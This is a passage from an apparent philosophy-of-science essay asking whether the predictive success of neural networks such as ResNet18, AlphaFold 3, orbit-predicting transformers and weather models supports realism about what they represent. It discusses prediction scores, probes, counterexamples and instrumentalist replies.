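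Correct answers at the first hospital have some value even if they are accommodations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober that when a scientist builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, her success is evidence that she did not overfit the first part. Researchers do almost the same thing when they set aside a test set. But the test at the first hospital cannot distinguish a network that recognises tumour cells from one that recognises the shade of purple those cells take on in that laboratory, whereas the test at the second hospital can, at least to some extent.

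Other philosophers would call the second test novel even if it shares something with the training data. On Mario Alai's account, for example, a fact is novel for a theory if building the theory did not require it, if it was improbable beforehand, and if it differs in kind from the data used to build the theory. The last two conditions come in degrees. The second hospital's patches meet them better than new patches from the first hospital do, though neither set is very unlike the training data.

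### The prediction score

Pizzochero and Ratti also try to measure how much of an answer is prediction. Just before ResNet18 gives its answer, it turns a patch into a list of 512 numbers. They rescale each list so that it is a vector of length 1, and find the k training patches whose vectors lie closest to that of the new patch. If D is the average distance to these neighbours, the prediction score is

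S = D / √2.

A score of 0 means that the new vector coincides with training vectors. A score of 1 means that it is at right angles to all of them, which is as far apart as these vectors can be. If each vector had two numbers instead of 512, a training patch at (1, 0) and a new patch at (0.8, 0.6) would be about 0.63 apart, giving a score of 0.45 for k = 1.

The scores for the second hospital were low. With k = 10, the median was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for incorrect ones, and no correct answer scored above 0.36. Among correct answers, higher scores went with lower confidence (rank correlation −0.85 at k = 100). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that correct answers depend mostly on patterns from training, and that networks do worst on the inputs where success would be of the kind realists value.

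Pizzochero and Ratti ran a similar test on ESM-2, the protein language model whose attention weights match many contacts. They took 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ended, and hid 15 percent of the residues. ESM-2 filled in 5,583 of the hidden residues correctly. They then compared the proteins with 10,000 older sequences that stood in for the full training set, and found a median score of 0.17 for k = 10. The full training set would contain closer neighbours, so the true scores should be lower.

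The paper appeared only in November 2026, and critics do not yet seem to have answered it in print. But the score has a serious problem, because it measures distance between a network's own representations rather than between the inputs they come from. A network might learn to tell even numbers from odd ones using examples below 1,000, and come to represent all even numbers with one vector and all odd numbers with another. If it then correctly classifies a fifty-digit number, the score is 0, because that number has the same vector as hundreds of training examples. By this measure, the network's most impressive success would be a pure accommodation. The better a network ignores irrelevant differences, the lower its scores will be, however unusual the inputs are.

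The hospital results suggest that this worry applies in practice. For correct answers on new patches, the median score was 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.18 at k = 1,000 for the first hospital, and 0.10 and 0.19 for the second. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as further evidence that answers at the second hospital are mostly accommodations. But the scores are almost the same even though the two cases differ under their criterion. The network may simply have learned to ignore the staining.

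The correlation with confidence is also less informative than it looks. The training patches form two clusters, one for each answer. A patch that lands between them is far from the training patches, but it is also near the boundary between the two answers, where the network's confidence is bound to be low. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the geometry of the vectors. A measure that did not depend on the network, such as one based on the patches' colours or on how each laboratory prepared its slides, would give better evidence.

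In the protein test, Pizzochero and Ratti average the vectors of all the residues in a protein, so an easy guess and a hard one in the same protein get the same score. It is also difficult to tell whether 0.17 is low without knowing what a randomly shuffled sequence would score. Even so, their conclusion may well be right about these proteins, since, as they point out, most new database entries are related to old ones.

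### Why general relativity is supposed to be different

Pizzochero and Ratti themselves raise the objection that if an answer is an accommodation whenever it depends on patterns in earlier data, the predictions of ordinary theories might be accommodations too. General relativity implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, and measurements during the eclipse of 1919 supported this prediction. But the bending depends on a gravitational structure that was already present in the data available to Einstein.

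They reply that Einstein chose the theory partly for its fit to data and partly because of principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence principle (roughly, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally). Part of what the theory implies about starlight follows from these principles, and that part is a prediction. The constraints on a network are more generic. The same design and training procedure can be used for tumours or traffic signs, so almost everything the network gets right about a new input comes from its training data.

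This is a real difference between general relativity and ResNet18, but it does not separate theories from networks in general. The designers of AlphaFold2 built in geometric rules that all proteins obey. The imaginary symmetric energy network gives the right answer for a rotated molecule because of its design, not because of any pattern in its training data. By Pizzochero and Ratti's own standard, that answer is largely a prediction. Conversely, the student's straight line is an accommodation machine, as is any empirical law that scientists found only by fitting a curve.

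John Worrall uses a different test for which successes support a theory. In one of his examples, physicists use the pattern of light and dark bands from an experiment with two slits to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. This gives little support to the wave theory, because the physicists used the bands to fill in a number the theory left open. But if the theory, with that wavelength, then correctly predicts the result of an experiment with one slit, Worrall counts this as full support, even though the wavelength came from data. A trained network that succeeds in a new setting, with its parameters fixed, is in a similar position, except that it has no core theory like the wave theory for the success to support.

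### The dilemma for the no-miracles argument

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel argued that accurate networks are likely to succeed, and by success they meant making novel predictions. Pizzochero and Ratti think the argument fails whether success is defined strictly or loosely. If success requires pure predictions, networks almost never succeed, so accurate ones are not likely to. If any correct answers on unseen inputs count, a network can succeed by relying on how a hospital stains its tissue slides, and its success is not evidence that it represents the disease.

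A defender could instead require success on substantially different inputs, such as data from another hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that such success would raise our confidence that the network has found the right patterns. But they say these successes are still mostly accommodations. Training explains them, so they would not be miraculous even if the network were inaccurate.

A realist can give up pure predictions without losing any evidence, because Pizzochero and Ratti define them so that they could be correct only by luck, and lucky guesses don't support realism.

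Requiring success after a change is a much better option than they allow. Suppose that half of a laboratory's networks rely on tumour cells and half on colours peculiar to one hospital, and that 90 percent of each kind pass a test at that hospital. We then can't tell from a pass which kind a network is. Suppose also that at a second hospital, 90 percent of the first kind pass but only 20 percent of the second. A network that passes there has a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, of relying on tumour cells. This result depends on how often the wrong kind of network would pass, not on whether a network's answers count as predictions or accommodations.

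Deborah Mayo makes a similar point about theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone calculates the average of a class's test scores and states it. They constructed the claim to fit the scores, but it could not have fitted them if it were false. The claim has therefore passed a severe test even though it is an accommodation.

Testing at a second hospital is not a very severe test, however. Both hospitals used the same two dyes, and a pattern that holds at both could still come from something they share other than the disease.

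### Selection and accuracy as explanations

Pizzochero and Ratti could still insist that once training has explained a network's success, accuracy has nothing left to explain. Philosophers have argued about a similar claim since 1980, when van Fraassen offered a Darwinian explanation of the success of science. A Darwinist can explain why a mouse runs from a cat by pointing out that animals that failed to cope with their enemies died out, without adding that the mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. In the same way, van Fraassen argued, current theories are successful because scientists discarded the unsuccessful ones, and we need not add that the remaining theories are true.

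Jarrett Leplin replied in 1997 with an example from tennis. The strict selection of entrants explains why the Wimbledon final has great players in it, but not why these particular people are great. Things like their technique and athleticism explain that. *Antirealist Explanations of the Success of Science* agrees with Leplin that van Fraassen's explanation is not the kind of alternative that realists asked for.

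Rowbottom and colleagues apply the reply to AlphaFold2. If a program with the same parameters had appeared on a server by chance, without training, it would predict protein shapes equally well. Training explains how AlphaFold2's makers got such a program, but something about the program as it is now must explain why it works.

The two explanations can therefore both be true. Dellsén makes the same point about accommodation against Leplin, who held elsewhere that a theory's fit to data needs no further explanation if someone built it to fit. Dellsén objects that a theory can fit the data both because it was built to and because it is correct. The objection also applies to Pizzochero and Ratti's claim that a model's success is no miracle because the model was trained.

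But two explanations can be compatible without both being true. Kok Yong Lee thinks that truth and selection complement each other in explaining a theory's success, just as an elephant's genes and the history of selection that favoured those genes both explain its long nose. *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science* objects that this assumes what antirealists deny. We don't say that Zeus's anger complements the collision of warm and cold air as an explanation of lightning, because we don't believe that Zeus's anger causes lightning.

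Training can explain a network's correct answer at the second hospital only if it left something inside the network that responds to a pattern also present at that hospital. To that extent, Pizzochero and Ratti's selection explanation depends on the claim that the network has captured a real pattern, rather than competing with it.

A realist about the target wants more than this. The pattern might be the shape of tumour cells or something that usually accompanies them, and a model that relies on the latter may fail where the two don't occur together. Van Fraassen could accept this, since he said that the surviving theories had latched on to actual regularities in nature. He denied only that we need to believe their claims about the unobservable things behind those regularities.

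## Accurate prediction without the right internal structure

The no-miracles argument for networks assumes that a system is unlikely to succeed unless it represents its target accurately. The copying tide predictor is an imaginary counterexample, but researchers have also tested the assumption on real networks in areas where the physics is well understood. A few have looked inside the networks, but most have tested only behaviour, using tasks or inputs for which the correct physics and a mere fit to the data should give different answers.

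### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

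Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on a new task) to output the force on a planet. They gave it the correct force at 1 percent of the points on our own solar system's orbits and had it fill in the rest. Its answers were poor, while a simple comparison method given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same amount of data.

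They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance.

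The test of force strength was partly unfair because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the training data contained almost no information about m₁. But the network also failed when Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each orbit, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. It failed again when they trained it on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits reveal both masses. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

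All of this evidence concerns the network's behaviour after fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues chose not to examine the network's internals, so it may have computed something like a force when it predicted orbits, but in a form that fine-tuning did not reuse.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of the same network and found a more basic problem. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They used a linear probe, a simple regression that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers, to recover the coordinates from the vectors it had learned for these symbols. The R² was only about 0.86, and the recovered map scrambled fine detail. A network cannot compute a force that depends on distance without reliably representing how far apart two bodies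 are.

They then trained their own transformers on idealised orbits. They supplied the positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted well, but whether a probe could recover the force precisely depended on how many past positions a network could use. Newtonian physics needs only two, because over a short time step Δt

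next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two positions encoded the force almost perfectly. The one given 100 encoded the ellipse instead and predicted more accurately, apparently because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose internals were less Newtonian. Liu and colleagues speculate that the more Newtonian kind would do better in situations unlike the training data.

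### Encoding a quantity and using it

A probe can recover a quantity from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that quantity. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, demonstrated this with a network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the activations along the energy direction with the value from a different state and ran the network for one step. If the prediction depended on energy, it should have shifted in line with the substituted value, but the correlation was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same activations to give the height of the pendulum's swing, which does depend on energy, the correlation was 0.97.

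They found a similar gap in a 158-million-parameter model of fluid flow. So Liu and colleagues' R² of 0.999, which comes from probes alone, does not establish that their network calculates with forces.

A physicist can calculate the swing step by step from the forces without using the energy, which stays constant as a consequence, so the pendulum result does not show that the network has its physics wrong either. As Liao and Cao acknowledge, the method can also miss a quantity that a network uses, because overwriting one direction leaves any copies elsewhere intact.

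Networks whose predictions break a conservation law seem to be better evidence against the premise. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that neural networks can approximate the motion of simulated objects while violating conservation of energy. In trajectories from one kind of generative network, energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because energy in the true trajectories hardly varies and even a modest drift makes the ratio enormous. A program that applied the correct law with small errors would also drift.

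### What researchers had to build in

Other researchers have recovered known laws from trained networks, usually with a good deal of help. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbital data. As Vafa and colleagues point out, Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, into the network's design. The network therefore had to learn only how gravity depends on mass and distance.

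Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, shows what built-in structure contributes by fitting two systems to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The baseline system learned curves that give the planet's position in the sky for each date. It reproduced the observations and captured Mars's periodic backward loops, but nobody could read the shape of the orbit from it without adding a model of the orbit. The other system had elliptical motion around the sun built in and learned only the numbers that specify a particular ellipse. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn concedes that the built-in structure may deserve much of the credit, but adds that Kepler, too, searched only among simple curves.

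Recent work has succeeded with less built-in structure. Liu and colleagues built in only continuous positions, noise and a short memory, and nothing about gravity, though they had to know about forces to look for them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026) describes networks with a design based on classical mechanics. Training them for prediction produced internal values that stayed nearly constant along each stretch of a trajectory, as a conserved quantity should, including on new trajectories with energies from the training range. More built-in structure does not always help. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, adding 1 percent noise to the data was enough for an unstructured network to beat one designed around energy on two of three systems.

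The clearest success comes from arithmetic. Freeborn repeated a well-known experiment in which a small transformer learns addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (110 + 5 gives 2). Freeborn trained the network on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest for a long time, before its accuracy on them rose sharply to almost 100 percent. A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into regular waves, found that the network's output scores had the kind of compact structure one would expect if they depended on the sum of the two numbers. Nobody had built in the rule for addition, although the training penalised large parameters, and without this penalty such networks can keep memorising indefinitely.

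The realist's premise holds in this case. Memorising the training pairs did not help with the other pairs, so a network without the rule had little chance of success. Predicting an orbit is different, because fitting an ellipse to past positions works very well. How often networks succeed without the right structure therefore depends on whether their task can be solved another way.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

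Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. When told where the binding site is, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand correctly in more than 93 percent of cases on a standard test, compared with about 60 percent for a leading physics-based program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether such models change their predictions when the physical reasons for binding are removed.

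Masters and colleagues began with CDK2, a protein that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP, partly through positively charged residues. They replaced every residue in contact with ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that had held ATP in place. Four co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, still put ATP in the same site. They then replaced the same residues with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should have filled the site and pushed ATP out. The models adapted somewhat, but two of them left ATP entirely inside the site, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms.

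The models might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data, but three of the four behaved in much the same way on a second protein and ligand that were not in it. Masters and colleagues also made all three kinds of change to 285 complexes, including swapping residues for chemically dissimilar ones, and ran the altered complexes through AlphaFold 3. Among its confident predictions, the ligand stayed within 2 ångströms of its natural position in 42 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the change, compared with 78 percent without any change.

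These are tests of behaviour, and Masters and colleagues derived the expected answers from physical principles instead of measuring the altered proteins. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would really float away, which makes the glycine result less surprising. The overlapping atoms are harder to excuse. The models' predictions did respond to some chemical changes, however. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which weakened its ability to form hydrogen bonds, one model moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first group, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

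*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions from AlphaFold 3 and a similar model, Boltz-2, with experiment. It finds that both have limited accuracy in predicting how far single mutations deform a protein, especially when the mutation has a strong effect. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of current co-folding models correlates strongly with how similar a case is to their training data.

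Real proteins move between several shapes, and physics determines how often they take each one. Boltz-2 turns random noise into a structure, so different noise can give different shapes, but rare shapes may take a huge number of attempts. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, found them more efficiently by repeatedly changing part of the noise and steering the search towards rarely visited shapes. Hasyim then corrected the statistics for the steering. The shape changes were physically reasonable, but Boltz-2 favoured shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and memorised some structures.

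That mixed verdict fits the evidence better than the claim that co-folding models have learned no physics. Still, AlphaFold 3 beat a physics-based program on the standard test even though its predictions often did not depend on the interactions that hold a ligand in place. This is a serious counterexample for realists who think the model's success shows that it represents those interactions.

### Weather models and physical balance

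AI weather models have done better on tests of this kind. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a network trained on reconstructions of past weather, in four standard experiments. In each, researchers introduced a local disturbance unlike the training data and tracked the simulated atmosphere's response. They judged all four responses realistic and concluded that the model encodes realistic physics for these cases. Physics-based models would have responded differently in detail, and the study did not establish whether Pangu-Weather differs from them more than they differ from one another.

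The evidence from real storms is less favourable. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather reproduced the warm core of a typhoon and the approximate hydrostatic relation, by which a layer of air is thicker when it is warmer. But its horizontal winds matched the pressure pattern poorly, and it missed the typhoon's strong vertical winds, probably because it was not trained to predict vertical wind.

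*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compared how well several AI models preserve physical balances. Every model preserved the hydrostatic relation best, with scores of about 0.89 to 0.90, probably because it is so regular in the training data. In some models, the balance between wind and pressure deteriorated as winds lost energy over many forecast steps.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested the relations between variables more directly. It ran 60-day forecasts with four models and, partway through, gave each model perfect values for one variable, such as temperature. In the real atmosphere, temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another, so a model that has captured these relations should also improve its other variables. The four models behaved very differently. Two models designed for general use, Aurora and Prithvi WxC,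 made sensible corrections to the other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long thought such corrections mostly failed. GraphCast, which Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel used to illustrate their argument, was not one of the two that did well.

Testing how a weather model spreads a correction across variables comes closer to testing its structure than a forecast score does, because a model can score well on each variable without relating them correctly. But it is still a test of behaviour, since a network could spread the correction using correlations between variables in past weather, without computing anything like the forces that produce them.

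### Real features and artefacts

Networks may also succeed using features that people cannot interpret. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether such features are real properties of the data or by-products of the method. The question arose from adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too slight for people to see made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

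Researchers at first assumed that networks fooled by adversarial images had fitted random noise in their training images. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary images well. When they trained networks on images without the features that people cannot recognise, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate, so those features had carried useful information.

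Buckner argues that a feature can be useful without being real, because it could be an artefact. A viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light source is and how bright it is. But the flare was never in the scene, and its shape and colour depend on the lens as much as on the light. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When an engineer adds smooth waves together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it. The engineer can locate the jump accurately from the overshoot but would be misled about the signal's value there.

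Features that people cannot interpret may also be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner therefore suggests several ways to tell real features from artefacts. One is to find out which choices in a network's design produce which features. Another is to see whether very different methods find the same feature, which resembles the argument from convergence between networks. Researchers can also manipulate a feature and see whether the world changes with it. Painting a lens flare out of a photograph does not move the lamp, because the flare is an artefact. But if a network predicted a protein's shape from a complicated pattern spread along its chain, and scientists could produce the shapes they wanted by manipulating that pattern, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Buckner allows that some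 sciences may have to settle for weaker evidence.

The network that recognised one hospital's staining used colours that really were on the slides, whereas an artefact comes from the way a lens or a network processes its input. A network can use either to produce correct answers for as long as the laboratory or the lens stays the same, without representing what scientists want to know about. Buckner's comparison shows that this is possible, not that it is common. The suggestion that protein predictors rely on features like these is speculation, as Buckner says.

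### Fragmented understanding

Freeborn proposes an explanation for the mixed evidence. On this view, a system understands a property of a target if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, fixed rules connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. Freeborn thinks networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured. They rarely use the variables in which the target is simple, they seldom derive regularities from something deeper, and the parts of their understanding are only weakly unified.

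Freeborn attributes this partly to the kind of function that networks compute. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into many regions and computes a separate linear formula in each, with the pieces joined at the edges. Training can lower the loss by adjusting each piece to fit nearby data, and nothing requires the pieces to follow from one principle. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins unrelated claims, so that evidence for one does not support the others. A patchwork network is monstrous in roughly this sense, as was the arithmetic network before it learned the rule.

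Research on the board game Othello suggests that such understanding might be real but limited. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without telling it the rules or showing it a board. As Freeborn recounts, a probe could recover the contents of each square with about 2 percent error. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board, which is evidence that the network used the information. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their own Othello networks to output the board, the networks often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. These findings are compatible because a network that has to predict legal moves needs only as much information about the board as determines those moves.

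If Freeborn is right, the no-miracles argument supports narrower conclusions even where it works. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel treated success as evidence for the overall accuracy of everything behind a prediction. But in a patchwork, success with one group of inputs is evidence about the pieces that handled those inputs and little evidence about the rest.

Freeborn's standard for understanding is low, however. Even the baseline system for Mars, which only fitted curves to dates, meets what Freeborn calls a very minimal version of it. Few instrumentalists would dispute a claim this weak, just as few would dispute thin quasi-representations.

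### Accurate about what?

A realist can reply that many of these networks do not misrepresent their targets. Planets move in approximately elliptical orbits, so a network that encodes the ellipse is accurate about the shape of an orbit, as Kepler was, even if it contains nothing about forces. On this view, Liu and colleagues' two kinds of network both support the premise, because each predicts well and encodes something true of planets.

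The reply is fair, but it works less well for the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, which had only a rough map of positions. Nobody has shown that it encoded ellipses. A realist who gives this reply also has to name the target beforehand. If they wait to see what a successful network has got right and then call that the target, no experiment could count against the premise.

For orbits, "this network represents where the planets go" is a safe claim, but it adds little to the observation that the network's predictions are correct. "This network represents the ellipse" is a stronger claim, which researchers could test by changing the encoded ellipse and checking whether the predicted path changes to match. "This network represents gravity" is stronger still, and the available evidence is against it for the network that predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Similarly, when AlphaFold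 3 still places a ligand in a binding site that researchers have destroyed, that is strong evidence against the claim that it represents the forces holding the ligand there, but not against the claim that it represents where ligands sit in natural proteins.

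## The instrumentalist position and the replies to it

AlphaFold 3 often puts a ligand in its usual place even after researchers have destroyed the site that held it. Someone who reads about such results may decide that networks are only tools, which could mean any of three things:

- The no-content claim: nothing inside a network describes anything beyond its inputs and outputs.
- The no-evidence claim: something inside a network may describe hidden parts of the world, but the network's success is no reason to think the description is accurate.
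- The prediction-only claim: science as a whole could give up theories and make do with prediction.

People can hold one of these without the others. Someone who shares Boge's doubt that a network's weights mean anything can still want physicists to have theories. A constructive empiricist is not persuaded that the success of theories about electrons shows that electrons exist, but still thinks scientists need those theories to design experiments.

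### Naked prediction

The statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker discuss the prediction-only claim most fully in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017). They ultimately defend realism, but only on narrow grounds.

An astronomer who predicts an eclipse from Newton's theory describes the sun, the moon and the earth as massive bodies that attract one another. A network trained on the dates of past eclipses might predict the same date without describing anything. Hooker and Hooker call such a result a naked prediction, meaning a number that comes without an account of what exists.

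Naked prediction is available wherever there are enough data, whether scientists have a good theory or have none because the system is too complex to follow. It therefore seems more central to science than theories are. Hooker and Hooker ask why scientists should not go further and treat explanation and unification as nothing more than predictive performance. Scientists would then stop using theories, and science would no longer guide beliefs about what exists. Choosing the task, the inputs and the algorithm would still take some interpretation, but nobody would need to interpret the relation between inputs and outputs.

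They judge the proposal by requiring any further aim of science to add something valuable that prediction does not already bring. The test is demanding because prediction also brings knowledge of patterns and control over events, so an aim fails if its only benefit is to help engineers build better bridges.

Simplicity does not settle the matter. Newton's law is much simpler than a network with millions of parameters, but a science without theories is simpler in another way, because it needs no forces or fields. Hooker and Hooker add that, with enough data, a network's predictions converge on those of the true model. Simplicity may also not be a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people chose either one disease or a pair of diseases as the cause of a patient's symptoms. A majority chose the pair only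 when they learned that it was ten times as common as the single disease.

They also consider the comparison of risks a draw. A scientist who believes in no hidden entities cannot be wrong about them, but may leave out an input that matters or use a network that is too small. Without a theory to show which inputs matter, the only safe course is to give all possible data to an unlimited algorithm, which no finite being can do.

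Efficiency looks like a more promising argument for theories. Physicists who discover the law of gravity in our solar system can apply it unchanged to any other. Hooker and Hooker consider the objection that scientists can always learn the relevant inputs and outputs directly, which would make the law just one route to the predictions. If so, they concede, our preference for the law is only "an affectation or cultural habit".

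They concede too much here, because the opponent assumes that scientists have enough data for every question. Vafa and colleagues' network could not calculate the remaining forces in our solar system when given a sample of correct values, whereas a physicist who knows Newton's law needs only the masses and distances. Scientists who gave up theories would predict less well when data are scarce, so the prediction-only claim fails even if prediction is all that matters. But this does not give realists a reason for belief, since an engineer can use Newton's law without believing that there is a gravitational force.

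### What remains for the realist

Hooker and Hooker think possibility and necessity may be an exception. A theory of physics describes what can and must happen in a system, as well as what does happen. They think a network cannot, even in principle, describe what can or must happen, because it has only data and relations among data. The difference might matter for prediction when a system goes through a bifurcation, a sudden change in the kind of behaviour possible for it.

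A simple model of a fishery shows what they have in mind. Let N be the stock of fish as a fraction of the most that a lake can support, and let h be the yearly catch in the same units. Suppose the stock changes at the rate

dN/dt = N(1 − N) − h.

A large stock then settles at 0.8 if h is 0.16, at 0.7 if h is 0.21, and at 0.6 if h is 0.24. But N(1 − N) is never more than 0.25, so if h is 0.26, the catch exceeds growth at every stock size and the fish die out. Anyone who knows the equation can work this out in advance. A network that had learned only the three settled values would probably predict a stock of about half the maximum.

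Hooker and Hooker suggest that computers may be unable to capture bifurcations because they round numbers off, while a bifurcation can turn indefinitely small differences into large ones. They do not regard this argument as final, and it would also count against a computer that solves a physicist's equations, since that computer rounds too. The lack of data from beyond the bifurcation is a better reason for doubt. But a network might still predict the collapse if it learned how fast the stock grows at many different sizes, instead of where the stock settles.

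The evidence from current networks is mixed and indirect. AI weather models have forecast record-breaking events and sudden-turning typhoons poorly. Nobody has shown that these are bifurcations, but the past is a poor guide to them. When researchers changed one variable partway through a forecast, however, Aurora and Prithvi WxC adjusted the others sensibly. That is a correct answer to a question about what would happen if things were different, so Hooker and Hooker's "in principle" now looks too strong. Networks still cannot reliably distinguish impossible states from possible ones. Co-folding models, for example, returned structures with overlapping atoms.

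A constructive empiricist can also speak of possibility and necessity without sharing the realist's beliefs. For van Fraassen, something is possible if it occurs in some model of the accepted theory, and necessary if it occurs in every model. The fishery equation is then useful whether or not anyone thinks it describes a necessity in nature.

The next reason is unification. Relativity brought mechanics and electromagnetism together, and Hooker and Hooker think this revealed something deep about space and time. Networks have made little progress here, if Freeborn is right that their understanding is only weakly unified. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, raise the possibility that machine learning unifies science differently, by treating many phenomena with the same methods. But we can use one method on both tumours and traffic signs without learning what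 they have in common. Unification is also an uncertain sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Milena Ivanova's observation that physicists generally regard the elegant Kaluza–Klein theory as a failure, while the less elegant Standard Model has succeeded.

Hooker and Hooker rest their case mainly on the inherent value of knowing what there is. People want to know what living things are and how the universe works, and even an accurate prediction does not give them this knowledge. No improvement in networks can remove this reason. But it is a reason to look for true theories, not to think that we have found any. It is a reply to someone who wants science to stop at prediction, but not to the no-evidence claim. It also does not help a realist about networks, since Hooker and Hooker think networks provide none of this knowledge.

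*AI as statistical methods for imperfect theories* points out that standard statistical methods are unsound when the model behind them is wrong. It argues that scientists can instead reason from a model's success in predicting observable things. On this view, black-box models are good for science because they let researchers draw valid conclusions without a true model.

### Networks as measuring instruments

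Another defence of instrumentalism is based on how scientists use networks. *Are the AI models used in science really models?* (2026) argues that in most sciences networks are measuring instruments, not models, though it allows exceptions such as neuroscience. It argues mainly against Sullivan, who thinks networks function as toy models, which show how something could happen. The paper tests Sullivan's view in economics, on the principle that an object functions as a certain type of model if people use it for the same purposes as models of that type.

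Economists use neural networks mostly to predict and measure. In one study, researchers predicted the returns of almost 30,000 stocks from more than 900 indicators and compared methods by their accuracy. Prediction problems like this are fairly rare in economics, because economists usually want to know what causes what. Networks help them study causes by turning images or text into measurements.

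The paper's main case is a trial in India by Kelsey Jack and colleagues. Farmers there often burn the stalks left after a harvest, which pollutes the air, and the economists wanted to know whether paying farmers would stop them. Burn traces fade within days and nobody knew when each farmer would harvest, so to find out who had burned a field, they trained a program to detect burn scars in satellite images. Using its results, they found that paying part of the money in advance reduced burning, but paying all of it afterwards did not. The program was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but a neural network could have done the same job.

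The paper then borrows the philosopher Eran Tal's distinction between an instrument's indication and a measurement outcome. The indication is a property of the instrument, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and the outcome is a property of the thing under study, such as the temperature of a liquid. A model connects the two. In the Indian trial, "burn scar" was the indication and burning by the farmer was the outcome. The program was the instrument, because the economists themselves supplied the model when they assumed that a scar meant the farmer had set the fire.

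This describes the satellite program well, but it suits forecasts less well. A burned field affects the light that reaches the satellite, just as a hot liquid affects the mercury in a thermometer. But next month's stock returns cannot affect this month's indicators, and tomorrow's storm cannot affect today's weather data. A barometer can help a sailor forecast a storm, but it measures the current air pressure.

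How people use an object also doesn't determine what it contains. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, has the same gear ratios even when someone uses it as a doorstop. So the argument from economics may show that economists do not treat networks as models, but it does not establish the no-content claim.

### Why a thermometer works

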